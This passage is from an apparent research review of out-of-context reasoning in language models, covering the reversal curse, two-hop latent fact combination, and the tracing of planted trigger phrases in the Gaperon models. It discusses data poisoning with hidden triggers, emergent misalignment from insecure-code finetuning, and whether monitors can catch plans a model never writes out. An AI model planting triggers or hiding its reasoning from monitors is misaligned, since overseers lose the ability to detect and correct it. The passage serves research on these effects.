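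Repeating the descriptions was not enough to make the model act on them. After training on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before finetuning, a difference the researchers attribute to noise in their scoring. With 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. The researchers had checked by hand that no paraphrase contained an example of the behaviour. Without the paraphrases, adding examples of three other chatbots performing their own tasks did not help.

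Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions in response to new prompts, but they improved much less at acting on them. GPT-3 could already write German, so the experiment tests whether a description can trigger an existing skill, not whether it can teach a new one.

A further experiment with the smaller model LLaMA-7B had a better control. The researchers finetuned one version on all the descriptions and another on the same data without those of Pangolin. They then used reinforcement learning to train both versions to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

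reward = sentiment + 10 × German

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and German is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. The version without the Pangolin descriptions learned to write more positive reviews and levelled off at a reward of 0.94, without ever discovering the bonus for German. The other version replied in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps and reached a reward of 9.16. This is strong evidence that the descriptions influenced behaviour. It says less about how reliably the model reasons, because reinforcement learning can amplify a response that is rare at first.

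### Facts that work in only one direction

The paraphrase quoted above puts German before Pangolin, and this order can be decisive. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for others the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

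When the question followed the training order, the largest model answered correctly for 50.0% of the name-first facts and 96.7% of the description-first facts. In the opposite order, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. Given the description of a name-first celebrity, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the data. They therefore lacked even the weaker kind of learning found when a canary ranks first in probability but does not appear in the output. Training on other celebrities described in both orders did not help, although models easily reverse such a statement when it is in their prompt.

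GPT-4 shows a similar asymmetry on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they did not know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* argues that the failure should not surprise anyone, because natural sentences are rarely reversible.

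For example, the 2025 paper contrasts "night and day", which suggests a stark difference, with "day and night", which suggests relentless activity. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) likewise notes that swapping two terms is a fair test only if the reversed statement follows from the original. This objection barely applies to the celebrity experiment, because the researchers intended each description to fit exactly one person.

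Later work links the failure to what the model has to predict in training. A standard language model that reads "A is B" learns to predict B from A, but not A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyzes a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One block of its weight matrix stores the links from A to B, and another stores those from B to A. The paper proves that training only on "A is B" statements leaves the second block at zero, so given B, the correct name scores no higher than any other, as in GPT-3.

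Other training objectives can avoid the problem. On one reversal task, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports an accuracy of about 80% for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

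Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether such methods give a model one representation of a fact that it can use in both directions. On a set of fictional celebrities, ordinary next-token training gave near-zero accuracy. Training that hid parts of each sentence raised it to 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B and 86.4% for BERT-Large, but accuracy fell to zero in both when the researchers never hid the name that the model would later have to produce. The activations for a fact and its reverse also remained far apart, and the researchers found no consistent linear step from one to the other. The models seem to have stored two separate facts, although a more complicated link between them is possible.

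### Inferring a fact that no document states

In the Pangolin and celebrity experiments, the training data stated the relevant fact outright. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, finetuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on observations that reveal a fact only in combination. In one example, the model learned to predict distances and compass directions between known cities and "City 50337", which was Paris, although no training document said so.

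A few distances are enough to identify City 50337. Suppose it is 6,650 km from Chicago, which places it on a circle around Chicago. If it is also 6,480 km from Nairobi, only two points remain, Paris and a spot in the Atlantic off Western Sahara. The Atlantic point is about 18,500 km from Sydney, while Paris is about 16,960 km away. One of the training examples gives the distance to Sydney as 16,900 km, so the city is Paris. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not simply learn the location from a nearby city.

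After training on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing among the five at random. It also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. But the hidden cities were all famous: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. A model that had only roughly located City 50337, the label for Paris, might still answer Paris because it is the most famous city in the area. A less famous city, such as Reims, would have been a harder test.

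The coin task required models to combine many random observations. They trained on single flips of named coins, some with a 70% chance of heads and others with 80%. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate when asked for a coin's bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave that answer a higher probability. This was enough to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

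In the function task, each example gave one input and one output of a function with a random name. GPT-3.5 could then write Python definitions for most of the simple functions, including unusual ones such as x + 883, but struggled with ones that combined multiplication and addition. It could also work backwards from an output to the input, which seems to contradict the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model can do this because it already knows how to invert simple functions. The model has no similar knowledge to help it get from an arbitrary description to the name Daphne Barrington.

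Two harder tasks gave mixed results. In one, the data came from two unnamed functions, and the model identified the pair more often than the baseline but still performed poorly. In the other, the model had to work out whether variables were 0 or 1 from whether sums of several of them were odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of finetuning it on them. It essentially failed on the city, coin and odd-or-even tasks. This suggests the finetuned models had inferred the hidden facts during training, since a model that only recalled examples when questioned would face much the same problem as one given them in a prompt. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers did not optimize the prompts or let the model write out its reasoning.

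### Inferring a persona from its replies

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the chatbot experiment by showing a model the behaviour and asking for the name. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation, such as rain for a wet lawn. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three personas: Pangolin, Albatross (which gives wrong yes-or-no answers) and Axolotl (which uses words that begin with vowels). They then gave each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies matched one of these personas, and asked the model for its name and behaviour.

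GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more German replies, compared with 49% of the time after seeing none. It failed to identify the other two personas, and replies full of words starting with vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. This is weak evidence of a general ability, because only one of the six combinations of model and persona succeeded, and GPT-4o already favoured that persona's name.

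The descriptions did seem to make Axolotl's habit easier to learn. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words beginning with vowels. The model that had already trained on the descriptions began half its words with vowels after four rounds, while a comparison model took all seven. However, the comparison model had no earlier finetuning, and the descriptions had also taught the first model to give shorter replies. Finetuning the comparison model on descriptions of unrelated chatbots first would have made the cause clearer.

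### Learning which source to trust

Planted data can also change how much a model learns from later text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and finetuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages. The first stage contained definitions of the aliases, along with questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings that served as tags. One tag marked reliable definitions, so if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. With the other tag, the definitions were unreliable, and "abc" might be defined as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the UK.

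The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it appeared across 20 runs with new random tags each time, so the particular strings cannot explain it. Training loss was almost identical for both sets of definitions, so the model had not simply learned one set better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training in the first stage changed what the model learned in the second.

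The model did not always favor definitions with the reliable tag. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the result reversed when they combined the two stages. In another test, the tag was right for only 95% of the people in the first stage. The model then absorbed false definitions with the usually reliable tag more strongly than true ones with the usually unreliable tag.

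Berglund and colleagues found a related effect with two invented news sources that gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. When examples in the training data agreed with one source 75% of the time, GPT-3 repeated that source's description of new chatbots in 92% of cases. This test only required the model to recall the description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source were inconclusive.

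The model probably does not check a definition's source when it answers a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a linear probe on the activations could not identify which tag had introduced an alias. But they also found that, after the first stage, a new definition with the reliable tag would change the weights in a direction closer to the one that would improve answers to related questions. This could explain why the model learns more from such definitions, but not why training produces the difference.

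### One added direction

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose that finetuning often produces these effects by adding a single direction to the model's activations. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, whose correction can in principle add something different at every token. When they applied it to one layer, the additions nearly always lay along the same line, both for text from the task and for an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The finetuned layer therefore computes approximately

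new output = old output + c × v

where v is a fixed direction and c is a number that can vary with the token. The researchers also trained such a direction, called a steering vector, without using LoRA. It produced out-of-context reasoning about as well as LoRA did, or better.

The account works best for a task in which models learn to choose cautious or risky options without any mention of risk, and then describe themselves as cautious or risk-seeking to match. For the cautious model, the words closest to the direction extracted from LoRA included "cautious" and "lowering". A general shift towards caution would affect both the choices and the self-description.

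For hidden cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so the change was not uniform across the text. Each model also learned only one city or function, whereas Treutlein and colleagues' models learned five cities or 19 functions at once. A single direction could hardly represent that many. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to all layers, the models learned the training task but almost never showed out-of-context reasoning about cities or functions. The simple mechanism may therefore not explain the results of the original GPT experiments.

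If the account is right, training finds a vector that makes the code name City 50337 work like "Paris" in distance problems. When someone later asks about the city's food, the model would use what it had learned about Paris, rather than deduce at that point that City 50337 is Paris. Evans's definition still covers this, because it allows the reasoning to happen during training, but the process is more like solving for an unknown than following a chain of argument. The learned vectors had little similarity to the difference between the activations for the real name and the code name, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors.

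### Association without cause

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that valid inferences and hallucinations can come from the same process of association. They finetuned five models on invented people. The data gave two facts about some people, such as living in Paris and speaking French, but only the city for the others, and the researchers tested whether the models would infer the missing language. They repeated the experiment with false pairings of cities and languages, and with arbitrary pairings such as countries with programming languages.

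The table gives the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top rank. Five of the ten were the right kind of answer, so a model that had learned only which kind to give would average 2.

| Model | City and true language | City and false language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
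| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models extended the true pairing to new people almost perfectly. Most also extended arbitrary pairings to some degree, even with as few as four complete examples of each. But several results are close to 2 or worse, so the models hallucinate less consistently than they generalize correctly. Knowledge from pretraining probably helps with the true pairing and interferes with the false ones.

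Huang and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer. It could learn the task when two of its weight matrices were separate, but not when a single matrix replaced them. They showed mathematically that training the separate matrices favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be low when a few shared patterns account for the whole matrix. Such a solution applies the link between a city and a language to everyone who lives there, whether or not the link is causal.

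Whether an inference counts as a "hallucination" depends on the world outside the training data. If everyone in the training set who lives in Paris codes in Java, expecting the same of the next Parisian is a reasonable induction from that set. Evans's definition of reasoning includes this kind of statistical inference, but a correct answer does not show that the model understands why one fact follows from another. Testing arbitrary pairings alongside meaningful ones would show how much of a result comes from association alone.

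### Spread to unrelated traits

Such associations could also make narrow training data affect a model's behaviour in areas the data never mentions. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models finetuned to write insecure code also behaved badly outside programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tested whether harmless data has a similar effect. He finetuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples of naming a favourite sports team from the American South, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

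The two models' political answers differed markedly from the original's, but mostly resembled each other and had no clear leaning. Both models sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original almost always chose 9. When Terry asked them to explain such ratings, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. Training the models to state preferences, or making them less coherent, could have caused the shift. Finetuning a third model on favourite colours would help to separate these explanations from an effect of sport. The similarity between the two regions' models already counts against the idea that they had inferred a regional identity.

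How far a behaviour spreads may depend on the setting in which the model learns it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments with four behaviours and two models, each trained under a fixed system prompt. The further the training prompt moved the model from its default persona, the less the behaviour spread to other prompts, though the strength of this relationship varied between datasets. Preserving the model's default behaviour during training also limited the spread.

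The stage of pretraining matters too. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same finetuning to successive checkpoints from a model's pretraining. Performance on the hidden-city and function tasks varied between checkpoints. Finetuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. An experiment on a single checkpoint could therefore find that this finetuning increases misalignment, decreases it or has no effect, depending on which checkpoint it used.

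## Why invented facts often fail to combine

Models often fail to combine even two planted facts, although the models that identified City 50337 as Paris had to combine many distances. Suppose a model learns from one document that Russ is married to Hay and from another that Hay was born in Showing. Researchers call "Where was Russ's spouse born?" a two-hop question, because the model must get from Russ to Hay and then from Hay to Showing. They call Hay, who links the two facts, the bridge. A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning can name Hay first and then recall her birthplace. In out-of-context reasoning, a model must answer "Showing" straight away.

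A correct answer about natural facts may come from memory, as with the Nobel Prize question. A model that names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have trained on a sentence that links her to the song. Researchers can rule this out for the invented Russ by keeping his spouse's birthplace out of the training data.

### Chance accuracy despite near-perfect recall

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, created 693 triplets of a person, a spouse and a city. For 450 "demonstrated" triplets, the training data contained the single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243 "undemonstrated" triplets, the training data contained only the single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for testing. With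 30 paraphrases of each fact and two-hop example, the training data came to 68,580 questions and answers.

The researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also compared the loss on the correct city with the loss on cities shuffled between the test questions. The two losses were almost identical throughout training, so the models did not show even the kind of slight preference for the right answer that ranking can reveal for canaries.

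Balesni and colleagues then tried two interventions on Llama's internals. The first was meant to make the model look up facts in the right order. A transformer processes its input layer by layer. If the link from Russ to Hay sits in layer 20 and the link from Hay to Showing in layer 10, the model identifies Hay too late to use her birthplace. They therefore trained the first link in each pair into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, then trained all layers on the two-hop examples. Accuracy stayed at chance. The staged training also weakened recall of the single facts, but not enough to explain a complete failure.

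The other intervention added a term to the loss to encourage the model to identify the bridge. At the end of a phrase such as "Russ's spouse", this term rewarded layer 10 activations that either resembled the embedding of "Hay" or would produce the word "Hay" if passed directly to the output. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the test questions, so the experiment could not show whether a model that has identified Hay internally can then find her birthplace.

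### When the facts do combine

Three further results show that it would be too strong to conclude that models are generally unable to combine facts, although the paper's earlier title, *The Two-Hop Curse*, suggests this.

When both facts about a triplet appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B scored above chance. Adding details about the couple between the two facts, such as their heights and their love of climbing, made little difference. Adding facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the loss was still lower on correct answers than on random ones. Llama also answered some questions correctly without any finetuning when the prompt contained both facts, shuffled among those of ten other triplets.

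The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems. As Balesni and colleagues suggest, when the model learns to predict "Showing" in a document that also mentions Russ, it can learn a direct link between the two without using Hay. Putting the facts in the prompt avoids this problem, but then the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights.

The strongest evidence comes from combining an invented fact with a natural one. For example, researchers taught Llama that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, then asked two-hop questions such as who created her favourite language or what year it was released. They used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts and 63 types of question, with no two-hop examples in training. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, but answered roughly 20%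 of the two-hop questions when it did not write out its reasoning.

Some of that 20% is guesswork. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) repeated the test with 18 sets, and Llama scored 8% before learning any of the invented facts and 17% afterwards. The increase still requires the model to use what it learned about Nadia, so it can combine facts. But it does so unreliably, since it would score close to 65% if it combined every pair of facts it knew.

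Balesni and colleagues studied this because it bears on whether a monitor could catch a model's complicated plans. If models could not combine even two facts without writing out the steps, such plans would have to appear in their written reasoning. The result with Nadia undermines the hope that models are limited in this way, although the failure with Russ and Hay had seemed to support it.

### Where the facts are stored

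The order of the layers cannot be the whole explanation. If finetuning placed facts in layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50%.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They finetuned OLMo-7B on new facts and tested whether it could combine each one with a fact it had learned in pretraining. In one dataset, the new fact was the first step of the inference. For example, the model was trained on the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo and tested on whether it could infer that the people in his city speak Japanese. In the other dataset, the new fact was the second step. The model was trained on the fact that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and tested on whether it could infer that he is the mayor of the city that contains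 the Sensoji temple. In both cases, finetuning raised the correct answer in the model's ranking of the possible answers.

The researchers found that finetuning stores a new fact redundantly, in both early and late layers. The early copy helps when the new fact is used in the first step of the reasoning, and the late copy helps when it is used in the second. When they finetuned only the early layers, the model could use new facts only in the first step. When they finetuned only the late layers, it could use them only in the second. Ordinary finetuning should therefore leave a usable copy of each fact about Russ and Hay in the layers where it is needed. Together with the failed attempt to force the order, this makes it unlikely that where the facts are stored is the main cause of the failure.

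### What finetuning writes

Balesni and colleagues propose that the model may represent "Hay" differently as an output than as an input. It learns to produce the name when it learns who Russ's spouse is, but it receives the name as an input when it learns where Hay was born. A two-hop question requires the model to use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second. Writing the name down solves the mismatch because the output then becomes an input. But the researchers acknowledge that the same mismatch should arise with Scala, where the model sometimes succeeds.

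Shi tested the idea by changing facts about real entities. For instance, he taught Qwen2.5-7B that gelato comes from Portugal, then asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. The model answered "Rome". After plain finetuning, the model could nearly always repeat the new fact, but it correctly answered only 30% of the 213 questions in which the new fact came first.

The model seems to look up the second fact from a representation of the bridge in its middle layers. Finetuning leaves that representation largely unchanged and mainly alters the final output. In a sentence-completion version of the test, Shi replaced the activations for "the country where gelato originated" with those the original model has when it processes "Portugal". Accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting activations for the old country or an unrelated one gave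 at most 20%. This is good evidence that the step from Portugal to Lisbon still works.

Shi then added a term to the finetuning loss that trains the model to form the right representation:

added loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the list of activations at the end of a phrase such as "gelato's country of origin", in the layer where the model finishes using the bridge. The target e is the original model's activations for "Portugal" in that layer, given the text "This is about Portugal". The term is zero when h and e match. Another term keeps the representations for other subjects, such as other foods, unchanged.

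This raised accuracy on the 213 questions from 30% to 71%. The original model combined its own facts on the same chains only 54% of the time. On the mixed natural and invented facts from Balesni and colleagues, accuracy rose from 17% to 49% for Llama, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. The two extra loss terms from the earlier study gave only 16 to 22% here, possibly because they target the word the model should say or that word's input embedding.

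Finetuning also changes the bridge more completely for some questions than for others, which could explain why plain finetuning sometimes works. In three models finetuned without Shi's added term, accuracy was 36 to 45% on questions where the bridge resembled the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14 to 24% on the rest. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* may explain this variation. It finds that a model can retrieve a finetuned fact while processing the entity's name or only at the last token before the answer. Retrieval at the last token may be enough to state the fact but too late for a second lookup.

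Shi's results do not extend directly to Russ and Hay, because his method copies a representation that the original model already has, and that model has never encountered Hay as a person. Balesni and colleagues chose names that are single tokens for Llama, including ordinary words such as Just and View for people and Nobody for a city. Before finetuning, the model's representation of "Hay" was probably closer to dried grass than to a person. In the mixed experiments, the bridge was always a familiar entity, such as Scala or Tokyo, so their success may depend on a natural bridge as much as on a natural fact. Two invented facts about a real entity would separate these explanations, for example that Nadia's favourite language is Scala and that Scala's mascot is a heron, but Balesni and colleagues did not test such pairs.

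### Structures formed in pretraining

Feng and colleagues offer another reason why familiar entities help. They argue that models learn to use stored facts during pretraining, when the text contains a consequence of a fact the model has already stored. A model that has stored which city someone lives in can use that fact to predict a sentence about the language spoken there, and training strengthens the parts of the network that make the connection. The model can then use the same connection for a new fact about John Doe.

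This account predicts that order matters, because a model cannot learn to use a fact from its consequences before it has learned the fact. The researchers confirmed this by continuing to pretrain OLMo-7B and three models of similar size. When all the consequences came before the facts, the models did not learn to draw such conclusions from new facts. In finetuning, models also combined new facts with known ones only at some learning rates. Balesni and colleagues report that neither learning rate, the number of passes through the data, nor paraphrasing explained the difference between their own two designs.

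The 450 demonstrated triplets did not help, which is puzzling because they should have provided practice in combining facts. A possible explanation comes from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 symbolic entities, along with 273,600 two-hop examples. They left 5% of the facts out of the two-hop examples, though the model still learned them individually. The table shows the model's accuracy on new two-hop questions, grouped by which of the two facts had occurred in the two-hop examples. The looped version passes its input through the same four layers twice.

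| Facts used in two-hop training | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | reaches 100% | 100% |
| Second only | improves late in training | 97% |
| First only | near chance | 97% |
| Neither | near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model identified the bridge correctly in its lower layers, even when it failed to answer. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up a fact that appeared in training only on its own. In the looped model, the layers that learn single facts also perform the second lookup.

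This matches the failure with Russ and Hay, since Hay's birthplace never occurred in a two-hop example. It also fits the success with Scala if pretraining text often combines facts about Scala with other facts. It fits less well with the results for the mayor of Tokyo, where a new fact did help in second position. Those results came from a much larger pretrained model, and a better rank is easier to achieve than a correct answer.

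The number of two-hop examples per fact also matters. Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 two-hop examples for every fact that occurred in them, whereas each demonstrated triplet supplied one two-hop fact for two single facts. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used two per fact, and neither an ordinary transformer nor a simple looped one ever correctly answered more than 1.2% of the questions about bridges that were absent from the two-hop examples.

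They then built looped models that pass the bridge to the second loop as an input embedding. Two of the three designs reached 98 to 100% when the loss covered only the answer. When the loss covered every token, as in ordinary language modelling, one of these two failed completely. The other peaked at 78% on average and then declined, with six runs ending between 14 and 86%, although it still recalled both facts. A test at the end of training could therefore miss an ability that the model had earlier.

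Some models fail to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on a trillion or more tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, then introduced three more people, each described only as born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and all the other models scored within five points of guessing, although they correctly answered at least 99.1% of questions about directly stated years. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the larger transformers' advantage.

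Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts were in its prompt, but it had trained on far more text and had also been finetuned to follow instructions. Allen-Zhu expects larger models to learn to combine facts. His results fit the idea that models have to learn this skill in pretraining, so a small model's failure to combine planted facts may have little to do with how it learned them.

### False successes and false failures

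On tests with natural facts, a model can appear to reason when it has only memorized the answer or guessed it from part of the question. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on real two-hop questions and counted only questions for which the model knew both facts separately. They also excluded questions that the model could answer with the first entity or the first relation removed. For example, if a model can name the spouse when the question leaves out the song "Imagine", its answer to the full question isn't evidence that it combined facts. Even after these checks, a model could still have memorized the answer to the complete question, so invented facts are still necessary.

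Planted facts can also produce false successes. In 241 of Shi's 300 standard test cases for Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer was the word the model had just been trained to say. Across three models, plain finetuning reached 81 to 89% accuracy on such questions, compared with about 30% when the trained word was only a bridge to the answer. A model that tends to repeat its latest training answer would do well on the first kind of question without combining any facts. Test questions should therefore have answers other than the newly trained word. Testing the model before finetuning shows how much guessing contributes, and rejecting replies that name the bridge excludes cases where the model wrote out its reasoning.

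When a model fails to combine invented facts, researchers need different controls. Correct answers to the single questions, and to the two-hop question with written reasoning, show that the model has learned the facts and understood the task. Putting both facts in the prompt tests whether it can combine them without written reasoning. If it can, questions with one natural fact show whether it can also do so with a fact stored in its weights. Replacing the activations for the bridge, as Shi did, can then show whether the model fails to represent the bridge or fails to use it. Researchers should also test several learning rates and checkpoints before attributing a failure to the model rather than to how they taught it the facts.

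## Trigger phrases: tracing a planted behaviour through the network

Shi showed, by replacing activations, that a finetuned model could still link Portugal to Lisbon. This method is easier to apply to a trigger, which researchers can add to a prompt or leave out. The comparison needs a control because a trigger also makes the prompt longer and adds odd words, which could affect the activations regardless of the planted behaviour. Researchers therefore also test a scrambled trigger or a fake one of the same length.

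Several such studies use Gaperon, a family of open French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, trained the models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and planted two harmless triggers, each three Latin words long. The first, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", should make a model continue an English text in French, and the second should make it switch to German. In one training example, the first trigger appears partway through a list of organizations in an English notice about broadband, and the list continues in French with schools and libraries.

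The researchers planted 25,600 examples of each trigger, and the models trained on each example once. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger worked almost as often, although German made up less than 1% of the training data. These triggers are convenient for studying the models' internals because a change of language is harmless and easy to measure automatically.

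### Activation patching

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total for that token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

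Activation patching estimates how much of an effect passes through one part of this network. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied it to the French trigger in Gaperon 8B:

1. In the clean run, they gave the model an English text followed by the trigger and recorded the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, which removed the preference for French.
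3. In the patched run, they repeated the corrupted run but replaced the activations of one component with those from the clean run.

For each run, they calculated the logit difference (LD), which is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. The component's contribution is

recovery = 100% × (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

The median logit difference was about 5.5 in the clean runs and −0.9 in the corrupted ones, a gap of 6.4. If restoring one component raises the difference from −0.9 to 3.1, its recovery is 4.0/6.4, or 62.5%. Some recoveries are negative, and they need not add up to 100% because each restored component still interacts with corrupted input from the rest of the network.

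The reverse experiment puts a component's corrupted activations into the clean run. If the model then stops switching to French, the switch depends on that component. A high recovery, by contrast, shows that restoring the component is enough to bring back much of the effect.

### From nine tokens to French

The model splits the three Latin words into nine tokens. Kulumba and colleagues found that the normal word order triggered French 98.9% of the time. Four of the five other orders worked in 96.2 to 96.6% of cases, but complete reversal worked in only 69.8%. Rearranging the words is therefore a poor control for this trigger. Scrambling all nine tokens is a much better control because it breaks up the words. French tokens outscored English ones for 12% of the scrambled prompts, compared with 98% of the triggered ones.

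Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 (of 32, numbered from 0) gather the information from the nine tokens into the last one. No head contributed more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together contributed 20 to 25%. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that different heads assemble different words and add up their results. This would explain why word order hardly matters, since a sum is the same in any order.

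The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes recognized ordinary French text throughout the network, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers and as French only at the end. The trigger's signal was still present in those layers, because corrupting the activations at the last trigger token in any layer stopped the switch to French.

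The feed-forward network in the last layer then turns the signal into a preference for French tokens. Its recovery was about 62%, by far the highest of any single component. Attention in layer 17 came next with 22%, but this figure varied widely between prompts, and further tests did not establish what attention in that layer does.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English, but they have doubts about the geometric evidence. They calculated this direction from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, subtracting the English activations from the French ones. The 30 differences pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal was best hidden, there was no stable French–English direction for it to be orthogonal to. They therefore rely mainly on the patching experiments.

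The probe results also have a simpler possible explanation. The probes were trained on sentences entirely in one language, so they may detect the language of the text so far instead of the language that comes next. A triggered prompt is in English apart from the Latin words, so classifying it as English would then be correct.

The random noise also caused the corrupted model to produce fragments of code or repeated characters instead of coherent English in six of ten test cases. The researchers therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The result for the last layer changed by no more than about three percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, so the role of the last layer is better established than the exact point at which the model assembles the trigger.

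Corrupting the last token is also an imprecise test of the trigger's effect, because the model predicts the next word from that position whether or not there is a trigger. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting it could make the output nonsensical.

### Overlap with ordinary language heads

Even if probes for French cannot detect the signal, the triggers use heads involved in ordinary language choice, as Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied all three sizes of Gaperon and compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin ones that had the same number of tokens in each word. They took each head's average output on prompts with the real trigger, patched it into prompts with a fake one, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of the French or German continuation.

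To find the heads that matter for ordinary French, they made the same measurement without triggers, comparing French contexts with English ones. They then took the ten most important heads from each experiment and calculated the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of heads on both lists / number of heads on at least one list

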